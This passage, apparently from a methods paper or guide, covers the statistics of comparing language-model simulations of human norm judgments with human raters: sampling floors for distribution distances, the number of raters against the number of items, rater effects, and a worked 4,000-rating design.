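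Scenarios can share a situation as well as a behaviour. In the study of American norms, all four models misjudged two behaviours at the cinema, mumbling and kissing, though in opposite directions. If errors also cluster by situation, the researcher can resample behaviours and situations separately, then keep every combination of the two.

### Model calls per item

Model calls usually cost much less than human ratings, so there is little reason to economise on them. The number of calls to average can be calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula, treating each call as a rater. In the 90-society study, measuring differences between societies with a reliability of 0.90 would take about three calls for Claude Opus 4.6, 14 or 15 for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 30 for GPT-5.4. Comparing scenarios within one society should take fewer calls, because the models' estimates differ much more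 between scenarios.

Calling the model more times does not remove its bias, and a small number of calls is enough to make a biased estimate look precise. In Huang and colleagues' example of a model that says "yes" too often, the confidence interval misses the true percentage after about 18 simulated answers.

### Why distributions need more raters

The sampling floor, the distance that chance alone puts between two samples, follows from the error in each answer's share. If a share $p_c$ of the population gives answer $c$, the share among $k$ raters has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)/k}$. The same holds for $m$ answers from a model that matches the population perfectly. The difference between the two shares then has a variance of $p_c(1-p_c)(1/k+1/m)$, and its average size is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. Total variation distance is half the sum of these differences,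 so

$$\text{sampling floor} \approx 0.40\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{m}}\;\sum_c\sqrt{p_c(1-p_c)}$$

In the running example, people rate one behaviour from 1 to 5 in shares of 7%, 20%, 46%, 20% and 7%, which gives a sum of 1.81. Two groups of 40 people are therefore about 0.16 apart. Quadrupling the size of both groups halves this distance.

The table also includes two models whose exact probabilities are known. One matches the population. The other varies its answers too little, giving a 3 on 70% of attempts, and its true distance from the population is 0.24.

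| Raters | Distance between two groups of this size | Perfect model's distance from one group | Too-uniform model's distance from one group | Ceiling for correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.933 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.982 |
| 160 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.995 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 1 |

The last column shows why averages need fewer raters. Each time the number of raters quadruples, the gap between the ceiling and 1 shrinks to about a quarter, from 0.067 to 0.018 to 0.005, while the floor only halves. This happens because the amount by which noise lowers a correlation depends on the noise's variance, which is proportional to $1/k$, while the amount it adds to a distance depends on its typical size, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

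Adding more behaviours does not lower the floor either. A distance cannot be negative, so chance errors on different behaviours do not cancel when the researcher averages the distances. With ten raters per behaviour, a perfect model's average distance from people would still be 0.23 across 10,000 behaviours, though the estimate would be very precise.

The floor depends on how people's answers are spread, which a researcher may not know in advance. *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) proves an upper bound that holds for any spread. The expected total variation distance between a sample of $k$ people and its population is at most $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{C/k}$, where $C$ is the number of possible answers. On a five-point scale, 500 raters are therefore always enough to bring the expected distance down to 0.05, though about 210 would be enough for the behaviour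 above.

### The bias in raw distances

The floor adds different amounts to different models' distances. With ten raters, it adds 0.23 for the perfect model but only 0.07 for the too-uniform one, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.24 to 0.08. It adds nothing for a model that always answers 3, because that model's distance is the share of people who gave another answer, which averages 0.54 at any sample size. Small samples therefore bias the comparison in favour of rigid models over those that vary their answers as people do.

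Subtracting the floor from every score would not correct this. The too-uniform model's 0.31 would become 0.08, a third of its true distance. Squared differences are easier to correct. If $\hat p_c$ is the observed share of people and $q_c$ the model's known probability, then

$$\sum_c(\hat p_c-q_c)^2-\frac{1-\sum_c\hat p_c^2}{k-1}$$

is, on average, equal to the true sum of squared differences. A researcher who prefers total variation or Wasserstein distance can report the floor beside the score. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) makes the underlying point that a raw distance without a baseline cannot show whether two distributions are similar.

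One way to estimate the floor is to split the human sample in half and compare the halves. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) did this for a questionnaire on belief in a just world. The two halves had a Wasserstein distance of 0.05, with 95% of splits between 0.02 and 0.09. Answers simulated with various combinations of model and settings had an average distance of 0.19 from the human answers, with a range of 0.04 to 0.36, so the best were as close to the human answers as the two halves were to each other.

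That comparison favors the models, because each half is smaller than the full sample. A perfect model with known probabilities would be about half as far from the full sample as the halves are from each other. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) used a stricter baseline. It drew new samples, with repeats, from the full set of human answers and measured their average distance from the original. This approximates the distance between a full sample and its population.

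Another remedy is to make the model's answers as noisy as the human ones. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares how people and models judge emotional situations. Each human figure was an average of about 3.7 ratings, while each model figure was a single response treated as exact. For a stricter comparison, the researchers added random noise of matching size to the model's ratings. This is fairer, but it discards information about the model, so more human ratings are preferable where a study can collect them.

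### More items or more raters

With a fixed number of ratings, every extra rater per behaviour means fewer behaviours. For a correlation, the best balance has a simple formula. The standard error of a correlation is about $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$, and correcting for the ceiling divides it by $\sqrt{\rho_k}$. If $r$ now stands for the model's correlation with the true averages, the corrected standard error is smallest when

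$$k = \frac{1-\rho_1}{\rho_1}\times\frac{2r^2-1}{1-r^2}$$

In the running example, the formula gives 1.5 × 3.26, or about five raters per behaviour. At the street-safety study's reliability of 0.138, it would give about 20. If the model's true correlation is below 0.71, the formula gives zero or less, so one rater per item is best for precision. The researcher still needs a second rating on some items to estimate the ceiling. The number of raters need not be exact, since with 4,000 ratings, any choice between two and ten raters per item gives nearly the same precision.

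Work on other kinds of rating supports the same conclusion. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that collecting one rating per document consistently gave a more stable ranking of the systems under test than collecting two ratings per document for half as many documents.

The balance changes for measures that noise inflates. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used the answer patterns in real datasets, such as judgments of toxic comments, to simulate people and two models. One model drew its answers from the same distribution as the people, and the other was partly random. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that a statistical test needed to show that the first model was better.

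With the second model's answers 30% random, the results on three of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Matching the most common answer: total ratings | Best raters per item | Total variation distance: total ratings | Best raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

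Google Research advises using more items to measure majority votes and more raters per item, often more than ten, to capture the range of opinion. It suggests about 1,000 ratings in total.

This advice needs care in a study of norms, because a thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight items. That can be enough in a simulation, where the same statistical process generates every item, but eight behaviours cannot represent what a robot does in a home. The simulation also collected as many answers per item from each model as from people, so part of the benefit of a larger group came from the extra model answers, which a real study could buy cheaply without recruiting anyone.

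The best number of raters also depends on the purpose. The large groups in the table gave the lowest p-values, which matter for detecting that one model is better. But the confidence intervals for how much better it is, measured by total variation distance, were narrowest on these three datasets with only five to seven raters per item.

Comparisons based on numerical ratings can need much more data. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even with 1,000 items, a test based on mean absolute error needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. Absolute error has a floor for the same reason that distances do. When they counted the items on which one model was closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding raters, because small changes in the averages rarely alter which model is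 closer. The total number of ratings needed also rises steeply as the two models become more alike.

### When the same people rate many items

Both simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, one person rates dozens of items, and a strict person is strict about most of them. Suppose raters' general leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If 40 people rate everything, the level offset has a standard error of at least 0.5/√40 = 0.08 points, however many behaviours they rate. Spreading the same ratings over 100 people lowers this minimum to 0.05.

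Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, calculated how many ratings are needed to detect a difference between models, with and without taking into account who gave each rating. For the toxic comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, taking this into account raised the number needed from 500 to 2,500 when comparing majority answers. When comparing full distributions, it raised the number from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20. In a dataset where 123 people had rated every conversation, and with a smaller difference between the models, 25,000 ratings were enough for majority answers when the calculation ignored who gave each rating, but even 50,000 were not enough when it took this into account.

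A confidence interval should come from resampling people as well as behaviours. This requires knowing which person gave each rating, and many public datasets omit that information.

### A plan for 4,000 ratings

The running example's 100 behaviours and 40 raters give 4,000 ratings. The table below shows how other ways of dividing those ratings between behaviours and raters would perform. The intervals assume that the behaviours are independent, and the last column uses the rating pattern from the distribution example.

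| Design | People | Ratings from each | 95% interval for the model's correlation with the true averages | Perfect model's total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 behaviours, 10 raters each | 100 | 40 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 100 behaviours, 40 raters each | 100 | 40 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 25 behaviours, 160 raters each | 160 | 25 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.06 |

For matching averages, 400 behaviours with ten raters each is the best of these options. Using 800 behaviours with five raters each would give the same interval to two decimals, so writing the extra items would gain nothing. The reliability of the averages is 0.87, and the expected raw correlation is 0.84, which the researcher divides by the ceiling of 0.93. The 400 items should be as varied as possible, because the interval would widen to about 0.84–0.95 if they were 40 behaviours in ten situations each, with errors correlating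 at 0.2 as before. Five to ten model calls per item would usually be enough, and a short pilot can check this.

For matching distributions, 25 behaviours with 160 raters each keep the floor low enough to separate a good model from a mediocre one. The researcher should read the model's probabilities directly or sample several hundred answers per behaviour. The floor would rise from 0.06 to only 0.07 with 500 model answers per behaviour, but to 0.17 with 20, which would lose most of the precision gained from using 160 raters.

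The weakness of this design is that it covers few behaviours. If the model's true distance varies between behaviours with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 25 behaviours is uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction. The researcher should choose the behaviours at random from a longer list, because picking only those likely to divide people would make the model look worse than it is on ordinary ones.

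A researcher with both aims can follow the street-safety study, which showed 16 "anchor" photographs to every participant and spread the remaining ratings over hundreds of others. Here, 100 people could each rate the same 20 behaviours plus 20 from a pool of 200, which again makes 4,000 ratings. Each behaviour in the pool would have ten raters, giving an interval of 0.85 to 0.94 for the correlation, as good as in the original design. On the 20 shared behaviours, a perfect model's distance would fall from 0.11 in the original design to 0.07. Because everyone rates those 20, the researcher can also see who is generally strict or lenient and adjust the pool's averages accordingly.
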